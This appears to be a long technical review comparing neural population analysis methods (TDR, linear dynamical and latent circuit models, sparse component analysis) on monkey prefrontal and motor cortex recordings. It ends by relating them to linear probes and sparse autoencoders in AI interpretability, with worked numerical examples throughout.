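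For example, suppose a path visits (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2). The direction (1, 0) accounts for all of the first three points. With the fourth point included, the best single direction accounts for only 97.5%. Sequential PCA therefore places a transition at the third point and takes (1, 0) as the early axis. Subtracting the component along that axis from the last two points leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2), which give the next axis, (0, 1). The best single direction for all five points is (0.96, 0.29), which mixes the two stages.

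The algorithm will divide any path that bends into early and later axes, so the division is not evidence of separate stages in the brain. Aoi and colleagues checked for such artifacts by shuffling the conditions, which removed the sequence. They also compared the rotation with rotation in random data with the same means and covariances. Motion, choice and context rotated more consistently than the random data, as did colour in monkey A. In monkey F, the path for colour showed no obvious rotation.

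The transitions coincided with a plateau in how accurately the researchers could decode the stimulus. They could decode motion within about 150 milliseconds and colour within about 200, and could predict the choice with over 95% accuracy 300 to 350 milliseconds after the dots appeared. This suggests that the monkeys had often decided well before the dots disappeared. The early choice axis alone predicted the choice almost as well as the whole choice subspace, so it is unclear what the additional dimensions are for.

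### Two mechanisms that fit equally well

The regression methods describe which signals are present at each moment but not how activity at one moment produces activity at the next. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted a model that does:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + d

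The vector y(t) contains the condition-averaged firing rates, and x(t) is a much shorter vector of hidden variables. The matrix A determines how activity develops by itself, u(t) contains the motion and colour inputs, and B determines the directions in which those inputs push activity. C and d convert the hidden variables into firing rates. The researchers had no recordings from the areas that send the inputs, so they estimated the inputs from the prefrontal activity too. They penalized large inputs, which made the fit less likely to explain all the activity through inputs alone.

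Context could affect the decision through either A or B. In the changing-dynamics model, the inputs are the same in both contexts but A differs, so the prefrontal cortex processes them differently. In the changing-inputs model, A stays the same while the strength and direction of the inputs depend on context. The researchers left out one condition at a time and tested how well each model predicted it, and the two did about equally well. Letting both A and B change did not improve the predictions, and a model in which only the starting activity could change did much worse.

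The best models needed three input dimensions each for motion and colour. The model with changing dynamics needed 16 hidden variables, and the one with changing inputs needed 18. They explained 27% of the variance in monkey A, in unsmoothed data that included neurons with weak or sparse responses. A more flexible model that did not require linear dynamics did hardly any better, so linearity was not the main reason for the low figure.

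Both models also reproduced the paths that Mante and colleagues had plotted on the TDR axes. Those paths are therefore not enough to tell whether the prefrontal cortex selects the relevant evidence itself or receives inputs that context has already altered. In the changing-inputs model, irrelevant motion was on average 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour was 22% weaker than relevant colour. The input directions for motion and colour also turned by about 33 and 25 degrees between contexts. These modest changes were enough to account for the selection.

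A small change in an input's direction can greatly change how much it affects the choice, because only part of the input contributes. Suppose that part is the input's component along the selection vector, the direction that determined how much of an input remained after activity settled in the 2013 network. An input at 57 degrees to this vector contributes 54% of its length. If it turns another 33 degrees, it becomes perpendicular and contributes nothing. Yet an axis halfway between the two input directions captures 96% of the input's length in both contexts, so on that axis the input would look just as strong when it was irrelevant.

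Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both models to a trained network whose inputs did not change with context. Only the changing-dynamics model matched the network's design, but both models fitted its activity equally well. A good fit alone therefore does not identify the mechanism. The changing-inputs model needed very many hidden variables and extreme amplification to fit the network's activity, suggesting a mismatch. Neither model showed these signs when fitted to the monkey recordings.

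Stimulating prefrontal cortex could distinguish the two models. When the researchers simulated a push to prefrontal activity at the start of the analysed period, its effect grew before decaying in the changing-dynamics model but decayed immediately in the changing-inputs model. An experimenter could apply such pushes along the principal components of the recordings, which do not depend on either model. Briefly removing the motion or colour from the display would be simpler, but the models' predictions would differ only subtly.

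Aoi and colleagues found rotation mainly after the early phase, whereas in the linear models choice activity rotates early, in patterns that decay with time constants of 140 to 224 milliseconds, and then moves into patterns that last longer and hardly rotate. Both studies seem to describe much the same activity, since the two choice dimensions of the linear models lie 35 and 22 degrees from the early and middle choice axes of Aoi and colleagues. The path of activity can bend simply because activity fades along one direction while it grows along another, so a bend is weak evidence that the underlying dynamics rotate.

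### A circuit with labelled nodes

Before the 2013 study, most circuit models of such tasks assumed that context inhibits neurons that respond to the irrelevant feature. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested whether a small circuit of this kind could underlie the mixed responses of many neurons. Their latent circuit model consists of three equations:

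y = Qx

ẋ = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

The vector x contains the activity of eight nodes: two for context, two for motion (left and right), two for colour (red and green) and two for choice. ẋ is the rate at which x changes. The nodes receive the task inputs u through the weights w_in and influence one another through the recurrent connections w_rec. The function f replaces negative values with zero. Each column of Q is the pattern across neurons that represents one node, and the columns are perpendicular and have length one. The output z indicates the choice. The model is fitted simultaneously to reproduce the recorded activity y and to perform the task.

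Langdon and Engel first applied the model to trained networks of 50 units, whose connections were known and could be compared with the model's. Fitted only to the activity of one network, the model explained 96% of the variance, and each of its context nodes inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. The network's actual connections, expressed in terms of the eight patterns, correlated with the model's at 0.89. Weakening the motion context's inhibition of colour made the network respond to colour when it should have ignored it, as the model predicted. All 200 networks they trained used a version of this mechanism.

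In both monkeys, the model yielded axes on which motion and colour signals were much weaker when irrelevant. These included the colour signal in monkey F, about which Mante and colleagues had reached no conclusion. The eight patterns explained 11.0% of the total variance in monkey A and 7.0% in monkey F. When Langdon and Engel set all recurrent connections to zero, the model yielded different axes, which showed little suppression and explained only 0.6% and 1.1%. They concluded that methods without interactions between variables are biased towards signals that context does not affect.

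However, the version without recurrence is not TDR, so its low percentages do not measure how much TDR captures. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that individual dimensions from their models explained 1–9% of the variance, and that the TDR axes explained comparable amounts, though they had prepared the data differently. Removing the recurrent connections also leaves the circuit unable to suppress signals. If each input feeds only its own node, a motion node without connections must respond to the same motion in the same way in both contexts. Fitting then favours axes on which the recorded activity does the same. With connections, fitting can favour axes on which context weakens the signal. Langdon and Engel acknowledge that the recordings contain both kinds of axis.

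The circuit model assumes that motion and colour inputs are equally strong in both contexts. If the real inputs were already weaker when irrelevant, the model would have to represent that reduction as inhibition between its nodes. The changing-inputs model of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues makes weaker inputs a serious possibility, so the suppression that Langdon and Engel found could arise either within the prefrontal cortex or before it.

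They kept only units with at least four correct trials in each of the 72 conditions, which left 483 units in monkey A and 323 in monkey F. They then used PCA to reduce the activity to 40 and 31 components, respectively, which contained about half of its variance. Fitting the recordings closely conflicted with performing the task well, so they weighted the two goals to make the model fit the recordings as well as possible while still performing the task.

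To check whether the task alone determined the circuit, they shuffled the neural responses across conditions and refitted the model. The shuffled fits still performed the task, but their connections were less similar to those of the best original fit than the other original fits' connections were. The recordings therefore influenced the inferred circuit. This control does not test whether a circuit with different nodes, or with inputs that change with context, would fit equally well.

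Langdon and Engel found the selection-vector mechanism from 2013 in their own networks too, and describe it as "a local linear description" of the inhibitory circuit, so they do not regard suppression as a rival to it. The link is easiest to see in a motion node whose state is its total input and which produces output only when that total is above zero. In the motion context, the total is above zero, so a pulse of motion increases the node's output and moves the choice. In the colour context, inhibition keeps the total well below zero, so a small pulse changes the total without producing any output. In a linear description of activity near that state, the selection vector gives the motion input a weight of zero, which is the same condition under which the 2013 network ignored irrelevant motion.

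### Signals that are present and signals that drive choices

Langdon and Engel used one of their trained networks to test whether a motion signal that can be decoded also drives choices. They trained a linear decoder to predict motion strength from the activity of all units in both contexts, and used its weights as an axis. The motion signal was equally strong on this axis whether or not motion was relevant, but on the latent circuit's motion axis it was suppressed when motion was irrelevant.

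They then stimulated the network by adding the same amount of activity along each axis. In the motion context, stimulation along the circuit axis shifted the network's choices as more rightward motion in the input would, but stimulation along the decoder axis barely changed them.

This does not show that the TDR axes are equally ineffective, because the decoder axis is a decoding direction, whereas TDR starts from encoding directions. The difference matters, for example, in a hypothetical population of two neurons where neuron 1 responds to motion m in both contexts, neuron 2 responds to it only in the motion context, and only neuron 2 affects the choice.

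A decoder trained on both contexts can read motion perfectly from neuron 1, so its axis is (1, 0). The encoding direction is built from each neuron's slope averaged over the contexts, which is 1 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2. Scaled to length one, this direction is (0.89, 0.45). An axis that captures only the suppressed signal is (0, 1).

| Axis | Readout in motion context | Readout in colour context | Change in neuron 2 after a push of length 1 |
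|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding direction (1, 0) | m | m | 0 |
| Encoding direction (0.89, 0.45) | 1.34m | 0.89m | 0.45 |
| Suppressed signal (0, 1) | m | 0 | 1 |

Stimulation along the encoding direction would affect the choice, unlike stimulation along the decoding direction. Orthogonalization could remove this effect. If the choice axis were (0, 1) and came first in the orthogonalization, the motion axis would become (1, 0), the same as the decoder's. The effect of pushing a network along a TDR axis therefore depends on how much the network's motion and choice patterns overlap, and cannot be predicted from the decoder experiment.

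A trained network may also be a poor model of the monkeys' prefrontal activity. Eight principal components captured 97.9% of the variance in the network's activity, whereas 40 captured about half the variance in monkey A's recordings. The experiment shows that a network can suppress irrelevant motion on the axis that drives its choices while the same motion remains fully readable on another axis. The strong irrelevant signals that Mante and colleagues found are therefore compatible with suppression as well as with the mechanism they proposed.

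Langdon and Engel could not stimulate the monkeys along these axes, so they looked at errors. If suppression keeps irrelevant evidence from affecting the choice, it should be weaker on trials where the monkey chose wrongly. They examined trials where motion and colour favoured opposite targets, since an error there may mean the monkey followed the wrong feature. In both monkeys and both contexts, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed on error trials than on correct trials.

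The comparison of correct and error trials links the circuit axes to behaviour, but only by correlation. A sensory axis that also picks up some of the choice signal could produce the same pattern. For example, if the motion readout is m + 0.3c, where c is the choice, and irrelevant motion of m = 1 favours the target at c = 1, then a correct choice of the other target (c = −1) gives a readout of 0.7 and an error gives 1.3, although the motion signal is identical. Langdon and Engel report that correlation with choice did not cause the suppression in their main analysis. The comparison with errors needs the same check, because the choice reverses between correct and error trials.

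Aoi and colleagues had interpreted errors differently. On monkey A's errors with the weakest stimuli, the decoded relevant stimulus had the opposite sign to the stimulus shown, while the decoded context was usually correct. This suggests that the monkey had misperceived the relevant feature rather than followed the irrelevant one. In monkey F, the decoded stimulus was close to zero and the choice signal sometimes appeared at the first time point, which suggests that this animal sometimes decided before seeing the dots. Aoi and colleagues studied errors on weak stimuli, whereas Langdon and Engel selected trials on which the features conflicted, so the monkeys may have made both kinds of error.

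## Reaching movements in motor cortex, analysed with and without labels

Every analysis of the prefrontal recordings used labels at some stage, so none of them shows what a fully unsupervised method would have found in the same data. Zimnik and colleagues (*Neuron*, 2026) compared supervised and unsupervised methods on data from motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement. They analysed recordings from reaching monkeys with sparse component analysis (SCA), PCA, several other unsupervised methods and three supervised ones.

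### The task and what labels had already revealed

At the start of each trial, the monkey held its hand at a central point while one of eight surrounding targets appeared. After a random delay of up to one second, a go cue allowed it to reach. It held its hand on the target for 0.6 seconds, received a reward, and returned to the centre in its own time. The recordings contain 124 units from monkey B and 130 from monkey A. For each reach direction, the researchers averaged each unit's activity over trials and joined the periods around the target's appearance, the outward reach and the return reach into one trace.

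They also subtracted each unit's average over the eight directions at every moment, so the main analysis covers only activity that depends on direction. The activity this removes, which is common to all conditions, made up most of the signal in the recordings that Kobak and colleagues analysed.

Earlier work with labels had found part of the structure. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, chose one 300-millisecond window during the delay and another around the start of the movement, and ran PCA separately on each. They calculated an alignment index by dividing the preparatory variance that the ten leading movement components capture by the preparatory variance that the ten leading preparatory components capture. An index of 1 means the two windows share the same dimensions, and 0 means their dimensions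 are perpendicular.

The index was close to zero in both monkeys, and lower than for dimensions drawn at random from the space that the recorded activity occupied. Most neurons were still active in both windows, so preparation and execution involve the same neurons in different patterns. The researchers had to know in advance when each process took place to find this.

### Why reconstruction cannot choose the axes

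An unsupervised factorization approximates the table of activity X, which has one row per time point and one column per neuron, as a product:

X ≈ ZV

Each column of Z is the time course of one factor, and each row of V is that factor's pattern across neurons. Now let R be any rotation matrix, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix I, which changes nothing when it multiplies another matrix. Rotating the time courses by R and the patterns by Rᵀ gives

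(ZR)(RᵀV) = Z(RRᵀ)V = ZV

Rotating the factors and adjusting their weights to match leaves the reconstruction exactly the same, although every factor may have changed. Because of this rotation ambiguity, reconstruction error can identify the space that the factors span but not the factors themselves, however good the recordings are. A method therefore needs a further criterion to choose among the rotations. PCA chooses the one that concentrates the most variance in the first factors.

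SCA favours factors that are active only some of the time because two processes will not always be active together if the brain can lengthen, shorten, reorder or combine them. A factor that mixes the two is active whenever either process is, so unmixed factors should be inactive more often.

The L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, measures this. Suppose two processes alternate, so that the factors are (1, 0) while process 1 is active and (0, 1) while process 2 is active. The L1 norm is 1 at every time point. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71). Both rotated factors are active at every time point, and the L1 norm rises to 1.41. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so total variance does not distinguish the two descriptions, but the L1 norm is lower for the true one.

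In *Sparse component analysis*, Musacchio (2026) isolated this effect in a small simulation with two partly overlapping processes. PCA found the correct plane, but its factors correlated with the true ones at only about 0.63 on average. Rotating them within that plane to minimise the L1 norm raised the correlation to about 0.85.

### The cost function

SCA finds the factors and their patterns together by minimising

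‖W[X − (ZV + b)]‖² + λ_sparse ‖Z‖₁ + λ_orth ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

where Z = XU + c, so each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity plus a constant. The notation ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries, ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm over all time points and factors, and b and c are constant offsets.

The first term is the reconstruction error. Motor cortex is much more active during a movement than before it, so an unweighted error would favour factors that describe the movement. The matrix W corrects for this by giving each time point a weight inversely proportional to the total squared activity at that time.

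The second term penalises active factors. Making Z tiny and V huge would shrink this penalty without changing their product, so SCA fixes the length of every row of V at one.

The third term penalises patterns that are not perpendicular but, unlike TDR, SCA does not require them to be. Zimnik and colleagues also tried a version that did require it. This version usually gave similar factors, but in one monkey it separated posture from preparation less completely.

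The fit starts from the weighted PCA solution and adjusts the weights step by step. By default, λ_sparse is set so that the sparsity penalty is initially 10% of the reconstruction error. The cost does not use the go cue, the target or the boundaries between parts of the trial. It also does not depend on the order of the time points, because every term that involves time is a sum over separate moments. Any sensible sequence in the factors therefore comes from the data.

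### Preparation, execution and posture

When the researchers extracted eight factors from monkey B's data, each was active mainly in one part of the trial. Three were active before movement, one of them only before the return reach. Three others were active briefly during the reaches. The remaining two stayed active while the monkey held its hand on the target, and together they roughly matched the hand's position. For every factor, one part of the trial accounted for more than 60% of its variance across directions. The results for monkey A were similar.

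The return reach provided a check on these interpretations. As the hand went back to the centre, the two posture factors returned roughly to baseline, and the pattern across directions in the execution factors flipped, as expected when every movement reverses. Preparatory activity reappeared only briefly, shortly before the return. The long plateau usually seen during the delay may therefore reflect an animal staying ready for an unpredictable cue, rather than the time it needs to prepare.

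The PCA factors mixed the three processes, and many were active through most of the trial. SCA explained almost the same variance as PCA with the same time weights, and predicted the activity of held-out neurons in a held-out direction equally well, so the two methods captured much the same activity and differed mainly in how they divided it into factors.

### Comparison with supervised factors

To measure how well SCA had separated the processes, Zimnik and colleagues built a benchmark with the supervised method of Elsayed and colleagues. They divided the trial into three kinds of epoch:

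- **Preparation:** from the target's appearance to the outward reach, and the last 300 milliseconds before the return.
- **Execution:** the first 300 milliseconds of each reach.
- **Posture:** the time between the end of the outward execution epoch and the start of preparation for the return.

For each kind of epoch, the method then found 12 dimensions that captured as much of its variance as possible, while keeping the three sets perpendicular. The researchers used regression to rebuild each SCA factor from the supervised factors of a single kind, and kept whichever kind gave the best fit. An SCA factor should fit well if it belongs to one process but not if it mixes several.

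The average fit (R²) was 0.93 for SCA and 0.79 for weighted PCA. Randomly rotated PCA factors reached 0.72, probably because a fairly good fit is easy to get with 12 regressors and a choice of three categories. SCA closed about three quarters of the gap between this chance level and a perfect fit, and weighted PCA closed about one quarter.

The researchers also tested supervision with incomplete knowledge. They divided the trial into preparation and everything after the movement began, as someone might reasonably have done before posture factors were discovered. This "naive supervision" gave factors that mixed execution with posture, and it separated the processes less well than SCA did. Execution and posture shared one label, so the method had no basis for separating them, and more data would not have corrected this.

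### Why demixed PCA mixed the processes

Demixed PCA also separated the processes less well than SCA, although it used correct labels. The method divides activity into parts by averaging. One part varies with time but is the same for all directions, and another contains whatever differs between directions. For each part, it finds decoding weights D and reconstruction weights F that minimise

‖X_part − FDX‖²

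where X_part is the part in question, arranged here with one row per neuron. Using different weights for reading the activity and for rebuilding it lets the method separate variables whose patterns overlap.

In the reaching task, the labels were direction and time. Preparation, execution and posture all depend on reach direction, so they fall into the direction-dependent part of the activity, and the direction label gives no basis for separating them. The resulting factors were strongly tuned to direction, as expected, but each mixed activity from several stages of the trial.

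The effect is even clearer once the researchers have subtracted the average over directions, because everything left in the trial-averaged data then differs between directions. If the direction part includes all of it, X_part equals X. Demixed PCA then has no other variation to separate out, and its loss becomes the ordinary reconstruction error of PCA.

### What the benchmark can establish

Zimnik and colleagues used labels to build the benchmark for "proper" supervision. They chose the epochs using the task's timing and earlier findings, and they call it a simplifying assumption that the resulting factors correspond to the true processes. The score of 0.93 shows that SCA recovered this division without being given it, but not that the division is correct or complete. If motor cortex also carried out a fourth process that nobody labelled, a method that isolated it could score lower than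 one that missed it.

The benchmark also suits SCA because its categories are periods of time, and SCA looks for factors that are active for limited periods. If some activity signalled the target's location steadily from the target's appearance until the return, a factor that captured this signal perfectly would be active in all three epochs and would probably count as mixed. Demixed PCA's low score is likewise weak evidence of how well it finds signals related to direction.

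Elsayed and colleagues also found that preparation and execution are separate, using PCA, which does not rely on sparsity. Their comparison with random dimensions makes a chance result unlikely. They still had to choose time windows, but this did not guarantee the separation, since the models of motor cortex they tested all predicted considerably more overlap.

### Other unsupervised methods

If the important ingredient is sparsity, other methods that encourage it should give similar results. Zimnik and colleagues tested three:

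- **Independent component analysis (ICA)** minimises the information that the factors share, which often makes them sparse.
- **Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF)** allows only positive factors and patterns, so factors cannot cancel one another.
- **PCA with varimax** first finds the PCA space, then rotates the factors so that at each moment a few are strongly active and the rest are quiet.

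For this comparison, the researchers did not subtract the activity common to all directions, because doing so creates negative values, which NMF cannot handle. They measured how concentrated each factor was by calculating the fraction of its variance in each of the three epochs and adding up the absolute differences between every pair of fractions. The score ranges from 0 for a factor spread evenly across the epochs to 2 for a factor confined to one.

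| Method | Median concentration, 15 factors | Execution factors shared by outward and return reaches, 50 factors |
|---|---|---|
| SCA | 1.30 | 78% |
| NMF | 1.30 | 56% |
| PCA with varimax | 1.12 | not reported |
| ICA | 1.05 | 26% |

The concentration score only loosely indicates how much of a factor's variance fell in one epoch. It equals twice the difference between the largest and smallest fractions, so a factor split evenly between two epochs still scores 1.0. SCA's score of 1.30 means that between 65% and 77% of the factor's variance fell in one epoch, and ICA's 1.05 means that between 53% and 68% did. These ranges overlap slightly, so the typical ICA factor may not have been much more mixed than the typical SCA factor.

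NMF matched SCA on concentration but captured much less of the variance. A posture signal that rises for targets on the right and falls for targets on the left needs both positive and negative values, which NMF does not allow. Ordinary PCA, factor analysis and sparse PCA all mixed the processes. Sparse PCA did so because it limits how many neurons contribute to a factor rather than when the factor is active, and most neurons in the population take part in both preparation and execution.

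Varimax approximates SCA well enough that the researchers include it in their software as a fast alternative. It can also be combined with labels. *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* aligns motor cortex activity to the start and end of a grasp, finds subspaces with activity unique to each, and then applies varimax within them to pick out brief responses. The method uses labels to find the subspaces and sparsity to choose the axes within them, much as Aoi and colleagues looked for rotations in the activity within subspaces they had found by regression.

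### Processes that overlap in time

Sparsity identifies the true factors only if they are active separately for long enough. Consider two processes that each last 100 milliseconds at a strength of 1 and overlap for τ milliseconds. While only one is active, a 45-degree rotation makes the factors less sparse, raising the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41, as before. While both are active, the same rotation makes the factors sparser, because it turns the true factors (1, 1), with a norm of 2, into (1.41, 0), with a norm of 1.41.

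Summed over all time points, the norm of the true factors is 200 regardless of the overlap, and the norm of the rotated factors is 1.41τ + 2.83(100 − τ).

| Overlap | True factors | Rotated factors | Sparser description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 200 | 283 | true |
| 50 ms | 200 | 212 | true |
| 58.6 ms | 200 | 200 | equal |
| 80 ms | 200 | 170 | rotated |
| 100 ms | 200 | 141 | rotated |

The two are equal when τ is (2 − √2) × 100, or about 58.6 milliseconds. The threshold changes slightly if the processes differ in strength or duration, or if there are more than two.

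Above the threshold, the sparsest factors are the sum and the difference of the true ones. The sum is active from the start of the first process to the end of the second. The difference is positive while only the first process is active, zero while both are, and negative while only the second is. A researcher might take the sum for a general movement signal and the difference for a signal marking the beginning and end of the action. Neither exists as a separate process, so the decomposition misses both true processes and produces two false ones, even though it reconstructs the data perfectly.

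Zimnik and colleagues consider this limit acceptable and perhaps even desirable, since it may be unclear whether two processes that nearly always occur together are really separate. A better experiment can sometimes settle this. In another of their data sets, monkeys turned hand pedals with the left arm, the right arm or both. Most neurons were active for either arm, but SCA found factors for each arm that were active whether that arm moved alone or with the other. If the monkeys had always used both arms, the data would have contained much less evidence for that division.

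### Splitting one process into several factors

A method that rewards sparsity may also divide activity too finely. Suppose an outward reach produces the pattern (1, 0) in two neurons and a return reach produces (0.8, 0.6), the same overlapping patterns as in the earlier example of choice and colour. With the perpendicular axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outward and return reaches have L1 norms of 1 and 1.4, for a total of 2.4. If the factors are instead the two reach patterns themselves, each reach needs only one factor at strength 1, and the total falls to 2.

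Without the orthogonality penalty, SCA would therefore tend to use one factor for each reach, making the reaches look like separate processes. The penalty discourages this split because the two patterns are far from perpendicular. When Zimnik and colleagues analysed the recordings with 24 requested factors and λ_orth set to zero, activity during outward and return reaches did split into largely separate factors. ICA, which has no such penalty, also split the reaches, and it spread the variance over nearly all its factors. With the default penalty, most of SCA's surplus factors contained only noise.

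The correct amount of sharing is hard to determine even with the penalty. The alignment index between outward and return reaches was 0.43 in monkey B and 0.29 in monkey A, compared with about 0.1 between the delay and the outward reach, so the two reaches share some dimensions. With eight factors, SCA described both of monkey B's reaches with the same execution factors. With 24 factors, some execution factors described both reaches and others only one, and in monkey A most described only one.

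The number of factors thus affects how much reuse a researcher sees. In Northwestern Medicine's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*, the senior author, Joshua Glaser, says that the brain uses the same mechanism for both reaches, but the alignment values support only partial reuse. Some of the neural difference between the reaches may reflect the movements themselves, since the return reaches were considerably slower.

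### Does SCA invent factors?

To test whether SCA finds stages that aren't there, Zimnik and colleagues applied it to the delay period alone. Preparatory activity stays fairly steady after its initial rise, so there should be no distinct early and late factors. They divided the delay into three parts and measured how concentrated the factors were in any one part. SCA's factors were not significantly more concentrated than those of weighted PCA (p = 0.68), so there was no sign that SCA had split a continuous process into stages.

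This control covers only when factors are active, but the L1 penalty also acts across conditions. For example, two steady factors could together encode the direction of eight evenly spaced targets as points on a unit circle. The L1 norm summed over the eight directions is 9.66 if the axes point at targets and 10.45 if they point halfway between them. SCA would therefore favour axes that point at targets, and rotating all the targets by 22.5 degrees would rotate the favoured axes too. Within a group of factors such as preparation, the exact axes may thus depend on the experimenter's choice of targets, so the group as a whole is safer to interpret than its individual factors.

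An artificial network trained to produce muscle activity for reaching provided a different test. Earlier work had shown that the network generates this activity with oscillations. A method that forced sparsity on the data might have broken each oscillation into a series of short pulses, but SCA returned factors that rose and fell several times.

These results are consistent with the cost function. When no sparse description exists, making the factors sparser usually increases the reconstruction error by more than it reduces the sparsity penalty. This depends on λ_sparse, the weight on that penalty. The reaching results changed little across about four orders of magnitude of λ_sparse, but at higher values the penalty outweighed the reconstruction error and the factors shrank towards zero.

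Recording too few neurons can cause the opposite error, because patterns that are perpendicular in the full population may overlap by chance in a small sample. When Zimnik and colleagues used only 20 of monkey B's 124 units, some factors were active during both preparation and movement. A researcher with such a small recording might wrongly conclude that the two processes share dimensions.

### Processes that nobody had labelled

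Zimnik and colleagues tested SCA in roundworms against behavioural labels that were not used in the fitting. They applied it to calcium recordings from eight male worms during mating, with 49 to 54 identified neurons in each. Separate software had classified the worms' behaviour into steps such as turning and copulation. On average, an SCA factor had a correlation of 0.47 with the behaviour it matched best, compared with 0.37 for weighted PCA. The neurons with large weights were also plausible. For example, factors related to turning gave a large weight to PVV, which earlier work had shown to drive turning. The advantage over PCA is modest, but this comparison does not depend on epochs that the researchers chose to fit a theory.

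*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* applied SCA because its alignment analyses required guessing which skills the animal was using at each moment. Zimnik and colleagues faced a similar problem with monkeys that turned a hand pedal for half a cycle to seven cycles. As in reaching, SCA found factors for preparation, movement (here, steady cycling) and posture. It also found factors that became active about half a second before the monkey stopped.

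No standard analysis of the task would have included a label for stopping, and demixed PCA, given the cycling direction and starting position, did not isolate stopping-related activity. Selecting signals by variance alone could also have missed some of the smaller ones, since each preparatory factor accounted for only 1–2% of the explained variance. A nonlinear version of SCA, which uses small neural networks to convert between neurons and factors, found the same four groups, but an ordinary autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the activity mixed them.

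The name "stopping factor" is still an interpretation, and Musacchio points out that such names come from the scientist, not the optimisation. The factors depend on the cycling direction and the final position of the hand, which is consistent with preparing to stop, the act of stopping, or both. To distinguish these possibilities, Zimnik and colleagues suggest telling the monkey where it will have to stop, then giving the signal to stop at an unpredictable time. The factors would point to preparation if they were active before the signal, and to the act of stopping if they became active only after it.

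## How probes and sparse autoencoders correspond to the neuroscience methods

Each layer of an artificial neural network turns an input, such as a word in a sentence, into a vector of activations, which researchers can analyse much as neuroscientists analyse population activity. Linear probes correspond to TDR because both require labels for the property of interest. Sparse autoencoders correspond to SCA, since both use a criterion for a good description of the activity instead of labels, and researchers interpret the output afterwards. The methods differ in their details, and several of the differences affect what a researcher can conclude.

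### The linear probe

A linear probe predicts a labelled property y from the activations h:

ŷ = wᵀh + b

The vector w holds one weight per unit, and b is a constant. If the property is a number, researchers usually choose the weights that minimise the squared error. If the property is yes-or-no, such as whether a sentence is in French, they pass ŷ through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−ŷ)), to get a probability, and choose the weights that make the correct labels most probable.

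A probe's good fit to its training examples is weak evidence that the layer represents the label. A probe on a layer with 4,000 units has 4,000 weights, enough to fit 1,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out examples and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

The held-out examples must also be separate enough from the training examples. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) analysed a transformer that had learned to use recordings of mouse visual cortex to predict what the mice were seeing. They trained a probe to predict the genetic type of the recorded neurons and tested it on whole recording sessions left out of training. If training and test examples had come from the same session, the probe could have scored well just by picking up quirks of that session.

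### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a large set of learned directions:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first equation is the encoder, which computes the latent activations z and uses ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each column of W_dec, the direction for one latent, by that latent's activation and adds up the results. The terms b_pre and b_enc are constants.

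Without a further constraint, many latents could be active at once. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, describes the common solution of adding an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The penalty also shrinks latents that are correctly active. Suppose a latent with a direction of length one should have an activation of 1. With λ = 0.2, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z is lowest at z = 0.9. TopK sparse autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty.

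Freeman and colleagues applied a TopK sparse autoencoder with 192 latents to the transformer's 64-dimensional output. They tried values of k from 5 to 30 and preferred 20, where the reconstruction captured 88.5% of the variance. Smaller values of k make the latents easier to interpret but lose more of the activity.

The idea came partly from neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces it to work in the 1990s that decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Conventional methods of this kind search for the best z separately for each input, which takes too long for a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder that estimates z in a single step.

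The latents are unlabeled, so for language models, researchers typically collect the texts on which a latent is active and prompt another language model to explain the latent, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes.

### Why a probe is not a TDR axis

TDR regresses activity on the variables to obtain encoding directions, whereas a probe regresses a variable on the activity to obtain a decoding direction. A simple formula relates the two kinds of direction.

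Let a be the encoding direction of y, and let r be everything else in the activations, including other variables and noise:

h = ay + r

Assume that y and h have mean zero and that y is uncorrelated with r. The weights that minimise the squared error of the probe are

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov[h, y]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov[h, y] lists each unit's covariance with y. Because y is uncorrelated with r, Cov[h, y] equals a multiplied by the variance of y. Therefore

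w = Var(y) Σ⁻¹ a

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the probe's weight on directions in which activity varies a lot for other reasons. The probe is parallel to the encoding direction only in special cases, such as when all units vary independently and by the same amount.

The two overlapping patterns from the orthogonalization example show how far apart the directions can be. Choice c changes the activity of two neurons by (1, 0), and colour k changes it by (0.8, 0.6). If c and k are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each neuron has independent noise of variance σ², the formula gives choice weights proportional to (0.36 + σ², −0.48). The table shows these weights scaled so that the first is 1.

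| Noise variance σ² | Choice weights | Readout, apart from noise | Angle to encoding direction | Choice variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1.33) | c | 53° | 100% |
| 0.1 | (1, −1.04) | c + 0.17k | 46° | 81% |
| 1 | (1, −0.35) | c + 0.59k | 19° | 40% |
| 10 | (1, −0.05) | c + 0.77k | 3° | 9% |

Without noise, the probe uses the separating weights, which remove colour completely by subtracting some of the second neuron's activity. When the neurons are noisy, this subtraction also brings in the second neuron's noise. As the noise grows, the subtraction adds more error than it removes, and the weights move towards the encoding direction (1, 0).

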